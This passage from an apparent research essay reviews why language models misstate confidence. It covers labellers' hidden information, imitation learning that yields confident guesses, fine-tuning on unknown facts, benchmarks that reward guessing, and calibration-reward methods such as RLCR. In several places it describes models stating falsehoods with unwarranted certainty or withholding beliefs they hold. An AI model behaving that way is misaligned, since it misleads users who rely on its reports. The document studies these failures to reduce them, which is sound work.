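A user who knows how the labels arose can sometimes undo the distortion. The engineer who relies on the partial test labels only half of the faulty programs as faulty, so a model trained on her labels scores best by reporting half its own probability of a fault. A user who hears 35% can double it to recover the model's 70%. He treats the report as evidence about the program instead of adopting it as his own probability. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey, credits a 1977 work by Morris with a similar distinction between experts, who see the probability they give as a reflection of what they know, and the person who hears it, who takes it as a piece of information.

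Corrections like this require the user to know a lot about the labeller. In the full Bayesian version, the listener must estimate how likely the expert was to give exactly this report if the claim were true, and if it were false. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that this is too much to ask of real people, given how many experts there are and how many things each might say. He adds that a listener often has no prior opinion on the matter. For example, someone who sees a hurricane forecast for London may never have considered the possibility.

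Roussos's defence of simple deference is relevant to whether predicting human conclusions is useful. He thinks people should expect to do better by adopting experts' probabilities than by keeping their own, even though experts aren't perfectly calibrated. A patient may well be better off hearing what a good doctor would conclude than relying on his own opinion, even if the model has a more accurate belief that it doesn't report. But no correction will help with the manager who labels every program 20%. A model trained on his labels gives the same answer for every program, so the user can't recover the model's own beliefs.

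### The conditions, and how they fail

The model is sure to do best by reporting its own belief if four conditions are met:

- The labeller's information covers the model's, or settles the question outright.
- The labeller reasons soundly from that information, and from the same starting assumptions as the model.
- The labels are probabilities or settled facts, not verdicts on questions that are still open.
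- The developer scores the model on the probability it states, using a proper scoring rule such as squared error.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since mistakes can cancel out. A labeller who overstates the risk in half of the programs and understates it by the same amount in the other half will still get the average right. A developer would need to know the right answers to be confident that the mistakes were cancelling out.

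Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree because they started from different assumptions. Suppose the model begins with a 50% probability of a fault and the labeller with 20%. Both then see a clue that is twice as likely to appear in a faulty program as in a sound one. The model moves to 67% and the labeller to 33%, so the model does best to state 33%. Some philosophers of probability accept either view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, orthodox Bayesians require only that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability and change correctly in response to evidence. Labels may also change the model's own belief. If faults are as rare as the labeller assumes, the model might learn this from tested programs and come to believe 33% itself.

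The fourth condition excludes plain imitation. A model that copies a better-informed labeller's written answers can learn to express her confidence without having the knowledge that supports it.

A labeller can also meet the conditions on one subject and fail them on another. Dorst and colleagues point out that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. A model that answers many kinds of question could therefore learn to state its own belief on some and the labeller's on others, and the user could not tell from the wording which he was getting.

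Giving the labeller all of the model's information is also difficult. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* considers the opposite task, giving a model everything its human demonstrator knows, and judges it very impractical because so much of the information in an interaction is implicit. If the developers leave something out, nothing alerts them. Informing the labeller seems no easier, since a model may draw on thousands of similar programs from its pretraining and nobody could give the labeller a list of them.

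### Seeing more and inferring more

Even if the developers managed to show the labeller everything the model had seen, that might not be enough. It depends on whether the model's advantage comes from what it sees or from what it can work out. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this distinction with the discovery of Neptune and with the drone.

Johann Galle's advantage was his telescope, which their diagrams show as an extra arrow carrying information into his decision. If a model has this kind of advantage, developers can remove it by giving the labeller the same information. In the hotel example, they could show the labeller the file that contains the missing routine. A competent labeller would then see how the routine counts the days and would no longer penalise a well-informed answer.

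The drone's operator already sees the same laser scanner points as the software, but can't interpret them. Suppose the software is 90% confident that an object ahead is less than ten metres away, while the operator has no idea and writes 50%. If she labels the training data, the software is rewarded most for stating 50%. She meets the first condition because she has everything the software has observed, but she fails the second because she can't draw the right conclusions from it, and sending her more scanner data wouldn't help.

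Friedl and colleagues attribute the drone's advantage to a better model of the world. They set aside differences in mathematical and logical skill, and assume that everyone makes the best use of their model of the world. But differences in skill matter too. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* gives the example of a model that copies a human who can use a calculator at a small penalty. If the model is much better than the human at mental arithmetic, it will use the calculator as often as the human did, even though the two have the same information.

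The same difficulty arises with code. If a program is complete and the labeller knows what it should do, the code determines whether it has a fault. A perfect reasoner would assign 0% or 100%, so any uncertainty the labeller or the model has comes from reasoning they haven't done. M and H must therefore stand for what each has worked out here, and the labeller has all the model's knowledge only if she has followed its reasoning as well as read the same code. In the hotel example, a hurried labeller with the routine open on his screen may still write "no fault" if he doesn't trace what happens to a guest who arrives on 30 December.

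## Imitating people who know more than the model

The tester's labels work well when the model states probabilities, because the model scores best by reporting its own belief. In imitation, the model has to reproduce what the tester writes, which reflects his having seen the program run.

### Guessing what the labeller saw

Leo Gao described the consequences in his 2021 essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. People often base their answers on something that appears nowhere in the text, such as a test they ran beforehand. A model that has to predict the answer without this information can only average over the things the writer might have seen:

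P(answer | code) = sum over possible test results of P(result | code) × P(answer | code, result).

Gao points out that drawing an answer from this average is equivalent to guessing the test result, choosing each possible result with the probability the model assigns it, and then answering as the tester would after seeing that result. The answer sounds certain because the tester was certain, even though it depends on a guess.

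Take again the hundred programs that each have a 70% chance of a fault as far as the model can tell. The tester runs them all and writes "This program is faulty" about 70 and "This program is sound" about 30. If the model gives "faulty" a probability p and "sound" the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7. A model that gave "faulty" 99% would average 1.39 because its loss on the 30 sound programs would be so high. The honest answer would be "This program is probably faulty", but the tester never writes that. Moving even a tenth of the probability to that sentence would raise the average loss to 0.72.

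So the trained model answers "faulty" 70% of the time and "sound" 30% of the time, and never outputs "probably". It can't distinguish between the programs, so its answers are unrelated to which ones are faulty. It correctly answers "faulty" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "sound" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so it is right 58% of the time. If it always gave its best guess, "faulty", it would be right 70% of the time.

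A developer can recover the missing 12 points by making the model always output its most probable answer. But the model would then answer "faulty" without giving a probability, so the user would have no reason to run a test before paying for a repair. The model still assigns 70% probability to "faulty". If its answers were sampled instead, a user could see roughly that share by asking the same question fifty times, but most users ask only once.

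Models that act have the same problem. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only one step ahead. Its teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it. Half of the demonstrations go left and half go right, so the agent learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is ten steps away, seeing one takes 81 steps on average, while walking straight in either direction would take nine.

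The teacher never shows the student how to pick an end and go to look, because he never needs to. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) identifies this as a general weakness of imitation, because an expert who already has the information doesn't demonstrate how to get it. In the hotel example, it would be sensible to ask the user for the file with the missing routine, but the tester never does, so a model that copies him won't either. Gao considers this a serious safety problem, since developers want models to seek out information they lack.

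The problem also arises when a model learns from a better-informed teacher instead of from human text. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and training pushes each token towards what the teacher would have written. The teacher's certainty rests on evidence the student lacks, so the training target overstates the student's chance of being right, and the student learns to state extreme confidence.

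### When a model treats its own words as evidence

In the tester's answers, the word "faulty" appears only when the program has failed its test. If the model treats its own "faulty" as the same evidence when it writes the next sentence, its estimate of a fault rises from 70% to 100%, although it has no new evidence about the program. If it had happened to write "sound", the estimate would have fallen to zero.

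Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and analyse it with a simple game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and what was in the boxes, but the records don't include what the expert was told. When the model plays, it picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The correct probabilities are

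P(prize in box 1 | the expert opens box 1) = 100%;

P(prize in box 1 | the model opens box 1) = 50%.

The solution is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, which is no evidence of where the prize was. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time. Three imitators that counted their own choices as evidence played twenty rounds each, and two of them settled on a bad machine. One chose machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. When the imitators treated their choices as interventions, all three were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

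Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the conversation reveals the hidden information, as it would if the user pasted in the test output. Otherwise the effect is hard to remove by training, because an expert would have to be available to say what he would write after each of the model's own choices. Recordings aren't enough. If the tester wrote "sound", the record doesn't show how he would have continued after "faulty". The analysis plausibly explains how one wrong guess could grow into a whole wrong explanation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

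### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

The labeller may simply know a fact that the model lacks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this case in a 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. If the training data gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction, and the model already contains that fact, it learns to answer from the facts it has. But if the data gives *Solo* as the name of the film about Han Solo, and the model has never encountered that film, it learns to answer without having the relevant fact.

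Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two possible outcomes of training a model to give an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise the answer, which neither harms nor helps much. Or it may learn to make things up, because it generalises from the example as developers want models to do. Developers can't easily keep such questions out of training because they don't know which facts the model has.

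A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT's results contradict it, because the version trained only by imitation made things up less often than either GPT-3 or the versions trained further with reinforcement learning. I think this objection doesn't apply to Goldberg's argument, which is limited to questions the model has to answer from memory. Ouyang and colleagues measured invention on tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text. The labeller and the model could both read that text, so the labeller had no hidden advantage.

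Another reader asked why a model wouldn't simply learn the new fact if fine-tuning updates all its weights. Answering that takes an experiment.

#### When the model knows more than the labeller

Labellers can also know less than the model. The skimmer labels only five of the hundred programs faulty, so a model that copies him outputs "sound" 95% of the time. It is right in 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 32% of cases, compared with 58% when it copies the tester.

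Gao considers this direction generally less dangerous. He has in mind a person who compensates by gathering information, whom a model would copy mostly by wasting effort and looking less capable than it is. That seems right for a cautious labeller, but much less so for one who skims and states conclusions without hedging.

Both problems can occur in one model, especially if the labeller is another model that has learned different facts. Goldberg points out that training an open model on GPT's answers teaches it to invent facts when those answers rely on facts it lacks, and perhaps also to decline questions that it could have answered but GPT declined.

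### What the experiments found

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested what a model does with questions it can't answer. They first measured how unfamiliar each question was by having the pretrained Llama 2 7B attempt it. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on the same training questions, changing only the labels.

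One copy of the model was trained on multiple-choice exam questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the other copy, the answers to the unfamiliar questions in training were half B and half C. Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar new questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers moved towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C. This matches Gao's formula, which predicts that a model will reproduce the overall frequencies of the labeller's answers when the question gives it no information about the answer.

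Kang and colleagues then trained three copies of a model on trivia questions, each with a different set of labels. The first copy, trained only on correct answers, gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second, trained with the label "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, increasingly said "I don't know" instead. The third had just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not the question was familiar.

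Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a larger experiment on what happens to facts the model already has. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions about people, places and works, and varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer in repeated attempts under ten different prompts.

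The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. With further training, accuracy on test questions fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after fifty passes when half of the data was unknown. When all of the data was unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

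Gekhman and colleagues also found harm on types of questions that weren't in the training data. They took this as support for Schulman's view that the model learns to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. More recent work suggests another cause.

#### Habit or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In their main example, accuracy on held-out facts the model already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained the model only on facts it already knew.

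Kaplan and colleagues then invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes, and assigned them to countries. If the model were learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should lower its accuracy on real places by similar amounts, since both are equally new. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy by up to 39 points, and the codes lowered it by zero to four. The researchers conclude that new facts mostly interfere with old ones stored in a similar way, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards putting Milan there too.

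Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found a local pattern in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and taught a model about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on one attribute of the other 1,000 more than halved its accuracy on that attribute for the people it already knew. A small amount of new information did more harm when the fine-tuning data included no familiar examples of the same attribute. The model's attention to the person's name also fell when it answered, and the damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording.

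I think these results revise Gekhman and colleagues' explanation but don't undermine Gao's argument. Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning, so they measure forgetting. Gao and Schulman are concerned with questions the model could never answer, which Kang and colleagues tested directly. Forgetting can't explain why changing the labels on unfamiliar questions switched a model from inventing answers to saying "I don't know". A developer may face both problems at once, and a fix for one won't necessarily solve the other.

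### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to put the labeller's information in the prompt. If the prompt includes the test output of minus 362 nights, the model can learn to infer "faulty" from it instead of guessing. According to *RAIL* (2026), a study of teachers and students who see different things, imitation loses nothing if, given what the student sees, the teacher's extra observations make no further difference to what the teacher does.

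Somebody then has to record everything the labeller relied on, which Gao thinks is impractical. Even with a complete record, the model learns to answer only when it has a test result, and users will also ask about programs nobody has tested. The developer needs training examples for those too, and must decide what the labels should say.

Labels could instead match what the model can know. The tester might set aside his result and write "probably faulty", as a competent person would after reading only the code. Experiments in *Bridging the Imitation Gap* support this approach, since students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) proposes a compromise for language-model agents, in which the teacher uses its extra information but must stay close to what an expert without it would do. The developer has to choose how close,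 because a tighter limit makes the teacher easier to copy but less expert.

Information is also riskier the more it presupposes the solution, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. By that standard, a teacher who has read the documentation for the date routine is safer to copy than one who has only seen the verdict.

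To adjust the labels for factual questions, developers must find out what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model 170 times per example, over 15 million times in total, to sort their data, and another model would need its own sorting. Removing the unknown facts then avoided most of the accuracy loss late in training without lowering peak accuracy. But developers can filter too strictly. Training only on the best-known facts gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for training on facts the model sometimes got right.

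Developers can protect a model's existing knowledge with less work than sorting every example, though these methods don't teach it to express uncertainty. They can stop training early, but the right moment may differ between tasks. Kaplan and colleagues froze part of the network, which prevented most forgetting but also kept the model from learning new facts. When they instead penalised the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, forgetting fell from about 15 points to two and the model could still learn. Dang and colleagues found that adding familiar facts at the end of training repaired much of the damage.

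The remaining option is to train on "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues put this label on every unknown example in a dataset that was half unknown. At peak accuracy, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all the questions, that gives:

| Training labels | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
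| "I don't know" on unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model made far fewer mistakes, but it also lost about one in six of its correct answers. That may well be worthwhile for medical questions but not for a pub quiz. Additional training no longer lowered the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, though it answered slightly fewer.

The labels also have to go on the right questions, as Kang and colleagues' random labels showed. Schulman had also argued that a model can learn phrases of uncertainty from examples without learning when to use them, which he hoped reinforcement learning would teach. Long answers are even harder, because a biography may mix facts the model has with facts it lacks, and someone would have to rewrite it to leave out only the facts the model lacks.

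"I don't know" is also an imprecise way to report a 70% belief, because the hotel's owner can't tell from it which answer the evidence favors.

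## Scoring stated probabilities against what turned out to be true

If the model answers "70% likely to be faulty", the hotel's owner learns more than he would from "I don't know". A developer can train a model to give such numbers by having somebody run each program and scoring the stated probability against the result. The label then comes from the outcome instead of a labeller, so the average label the model expects is its own probability that the program is faulty. With the right scoring formula, the model gets its best expected score by reporting that probability.

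### Proper scoring rules

Let p be the probability the model really assigns to a fault, and q the probability it states. Let a be 1 if the program turns out to have a fault and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule turns q and a into a penalty. The rule is proper if stating q = p gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other q does worse. Two rules are in common use:

squared score, also called the Brier score: (q − a)²;

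logarithmic score: −log(q) if there is a fault, −log(1 − q) if there isn't.

The squared score is strictly proper for the same reason that the expected label was the best report earlier. With the outcome as the label,

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The expected penalty is lowest when q = p. For a model that believes 70%, it is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

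The logarithmic score also has its minimum at q = p, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A stated probability of 99% for a claim that turns out to be false is penalized 0.98 under the squared score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

Some natural-looking formulas fail the test. If the developer uses the plain distance between q and a, the 70% model's expected loss is 0.42 when it states 70% and 0.30 when it states 100%, so training would push it to exaggerate.

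### Three rewards for the same belief

Language models usually have to give an answer as well as a probability, so the reward has to cover both. Suppose the model believes "fault" is 70% likely to be correct. Here is what it can expect under three different rewards:

| Reward | "Fault", 100% sure | "Fault", 70% sure | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point if correct, otherwise 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
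| 1 point if correct, −3 if wrong | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 1 point if correct, minus the squared error of the stated confidence | 0.40 | 0.49 | not offered |

With one point for a correct answer, the model should always answer, and nothing discourages it from sounding certain.

The penalty of 3 in the next row comes from a general formula. If the developer wants answers only when the model is more than t confident, wrong answers should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected reward for answering is then

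p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a 70% model should decline to answer. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and answering is worth 0.4. The user learns which side of the threshold the model's confidence falls on, but not how far from it.

Only the last reward makes stating 70% the best choice. If the model states its real confidence, p, its expected reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer it thinks most likely. Answering "No fault" with its real confidence of 30% would earn 0.09 on average, compared with 0.49 for an answer it is 70% sure of.

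The point for correctness is essential because a model scored only on its stated confidence could avoid every penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) warns that earlier calibration methods allowed this. It proves that adding the correctness point removes the incentive to do so under the squared score, but not under the logarithmic score. For example, if a model is 60% confident in its best answer and says so, its expected reward under the logarithmic score is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is worse than the zero it would get for a deliberately absurd answer at 0%. Under the squared score, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.36, while the absurd one still gets zero.

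Rewarding a stated confidence is closely related to setting a confidence threshold for answering. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with a rescaled threshold reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, where t is the threshold. They let the model state one confidence, then treat it as answering at every threshold below that number and declining at every threshold above. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward equals a correctness point (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that point. A user who wants a best guess and a user who wants near certainty can therefore use the same stated probability.

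### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models use the reward in the top row of the table. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a major reason why models confidently state falsehoods. A model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain will rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses, because only a guess can earn points.

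Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained made-up information.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

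| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking-mini. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 points per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored better by declining every question, because it was right on only 46% of those it answered.

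Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the t/(1 − t) penalty and to print the threshold in the instructions. (For t = 0.75 their paper gives the penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.) They think a few new tests of honesty would have little influence if the main leaderboards still rewarded guesses. Printing the threshold matters because a model otherwise has no information about how much certainty the grading requires. Some human exams use or have used a similar system, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

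#### Errors that begin in pretraining

The other half of the argument is about errors that arise before anyone grades the model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model that can't recognise a false date will also produce false dates. To make this precise, they turn the model into a judge. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability, and they test it on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. They then prove that

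rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − two correction terms.

One correction is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones. A person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers. The other correction measures a simple kind of miscalibration. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

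The calibration term is usually small after pretraining, because the pretraining loss is the logarithmic score applied to tokens. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which was good before reinforcement learning and worse after it. On such questions, predicting the next token and giving the right answer are the same task. On other text, pretraining scores the model on what people wrote, whether or not it was true.

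Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The point about grading is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of a model's guessing comes from benchmarks. OpenAI acknowledges that tests don't directly cause false statements, and they influence models mainly through developers who choose and tune models to score well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a more direct effect because it applies the same one-or-nothing score during training.

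#### Training a model on thresholds

Training on the threshold reward has proved harder than the theory suggests. Wu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on math problems. Each prompt stated a randomly chosen threshold, using the wording Kalai and colleagues had proposed.

The model's behaviour hardly changed with the threshold. It declined to answer too often even at t = 0, where guessing carries no penalty, and remained overconfident at t = 1. The ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve as the threshold rose. Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy, and switched to having the model state a confidence.

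### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues ran the main early test of the combined reward, using a method they call RLCR. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses how sure it should be and then states a confidence. The reward is one point for a correct answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs to answer. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared the result with a model trained only on correctness, both alone and combined with a second network trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

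Calibration error was measured by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. All the models were also tested on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
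|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward removed nearly all of the calibration error and barely reduced accuracy. The model trained only on correctness seems to have assigned nearly 100% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error was 0.37, exactly the error of a model that always gives 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time.

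After correctness training, that model still had some information about which answers were right, but its stated confidence didn't convey it. The average probability it had assigned to the words of its answer ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 72% of the time, while its stated confidence did so only 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems produced a similar pattern. Accuracy was 72.7% with the calibration reward and 72.9% without, while calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects it fell from 0.49 to 0.25. A version that first learned from 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty had a lower calibration error on other subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

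The gain came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

A confidence in one answer still doesn't show how likely the alternatives are. A doctor told that tuberculosis is 40% likely will want to know what accounts for the other 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR by having the model list several answers and scoring the confidence it gives each one. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis 30% each. On a medical dataset, models trained this way found more of the plausible diagnoses than repeated attempts by a single-answer model, an average of 0.77 against 0.65. However, their first answer was acceptable less often, 43% of the time compared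 with 55%.

### Problems with spoken confidence

Two papers from September 2026 argue that the reward is sound but that models have trouble learning from it when they state their confidence as text.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models nearly always stated one of a few high confidence levels, even when their answers were wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. This makes reinforcement learning difficult, because training can only reward numbers the model states. They prove that the training signal for any number is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that almost never states 40% therefore gets almost no training signal toward it, even where 40% would be right.

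During training with RLCR, Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model mostly shifted between a few common confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, in the final comparison across mathematics tests, RLCR improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones from 72% for the original model to 82%, so the method can do more than adjust average confidence.

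Their remedy is to teach the model by imitation to state a wider range of probabilities before reinforcement learning begins. They have the model attempt each question 50 times, then set a target for each attempt halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of that attempt. If it succeeds 35 times, a rate of 70%, correct attempts get a target of 85% and incorrect ones 35%, so the average target is still 70%. The model learns to state low confidence from its incorrect attempts, but it copies the reasoning only from correct ones.

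Adding this stage to RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy on both. It also reduced calibration error for the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing stated numbers with two reserved tokens in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence score is the probability of the high token relative to the low one. Because the network computes this score internally, ordinary training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to happen to generate a better number.

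The new method distinguishes levels of confidence much more finely than RLCR. On mathematics, it gave 372 usable cut-offs for deciding which answers to accept, compared with 15 from RLCR's stated numbers. When only the most confident half of each method's answers was kept, 98.6% of the new method's answers were right on mathematics, compared with 95.2% for RLCR. On code, the figures were 88.5% and 80.9%.

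Fan and colleagues also tested the models trained to state their confidence by averaging over the digits each model could have output, weighted by probability. For RLCR on mathematics, this raised the rate at which right answers ranked above wrong ones from 83% to 85% without retraining, so the single stated number had left out some information. The averaging didn't improve calibration.

The new method can also move the readout away from what the model believes. To reduce noise, its target mixes the result of one attempt with the average result of eight attempts at the same question. Suppose the model usually succeeds 70% of the time but has noticed a mistake in this attempt and now thinks it is only 10% likely to be right. With an even mix, the readout that best fits the target is about 36%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture biases the readout towards the average and doesn't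 guarantee calibration in general. A developer who wants the readout to be 10% would have to accept noisier training.

### Using real events

The experiments above use questions that somebody has already answered. Developers can also score a model on events that haven't happened yet. They might ask in June how likely a ship is to reach port by September, then score the reply in October. The reward then doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, and nobody could have told the model the answer in June.

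Scoring probabilities against outcomes is slow, and one event is very weak evidence of whether a probability was good. Even a well-founded forecast of 70% will score badly about three times in ten, so it takes many events for luck to average out. Developers can save time by using past events, but then they must make sure the model hasn't read about the results, or they will be rewarding it for remembering them.

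Randomness may also interfere with the training algorithm. RLCR and the two-token method both build on a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. Fan and colleagues cite work by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec, who found that GRPO makes models overconfident when outcomes are partly random. So even with a proper score in the reward, the algorithm may not find the report that scores best.

A forecast can also change the outcome. If the model tells the hotel's owner that his program is 90% likely to fail at New Year, and he repairs it in December, the program won't fail and the model will lose points even though its warning was good.

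### Calibration is weaker than honesty

A model's stated probabilities can be perfectly calibrated and still leave out most of its information. Suppose a model examines 100 programs and believes that 50 of them are each 90% likely to be faulty and the other 50 are each 10% likely. Its beliefs are accurate, so 45 programs in the first group have faults and 5 in the second. If it states 50% for every program, it will be as well calibrated as the manager who labelled every program 20%, but the owner won't be able to tell which ones to repair.

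In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about his work with Kalai, Vempala points out that any coarsening of a distribution is still calibrated. A model can give the same probability to cases it can tell apart, as long as that probability is right for the group on average. A calibrated model can therefore reveal much or little of what it knows.

A proper score does distinguish them. Stating 50% throughout gives an average squared error of 0.25, while stating 90% and 10% gives 0.09. In general the squared error has two parts:

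average squared error = miscalibration + average of r(1 − r),

where r is the share of faulty programs among those that get the same stated number. Lumping programs together leaves the miscalibration at zero but pushes r towards the middle, where r(1 − r) is largest. So a model that could tell the programs apart would give up reward by hiding it.

On HotpotQA, the RLCR model was right 62.1% of the time and had a calibration error of only 0.03. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% for every answer would have a calibration error of zero and a squared error of 0.24. The RLCR model's squared error was 0.21, only a little better. The correctness-trained model's was 0.37, so a model could achieve most of that improvement just by learning its own average success rate. The rest of the improvement and the RLCR model's ranking score of 69% show that it did learn something about individual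 answers.

The score alone doesn't show whether the remaining error comes from information the model lacks or information it has but doesn't report. The tests by Yamin and colleagues are more informative here because they compare stated probabilities with decisions, looking for information that appears in one but not the other.

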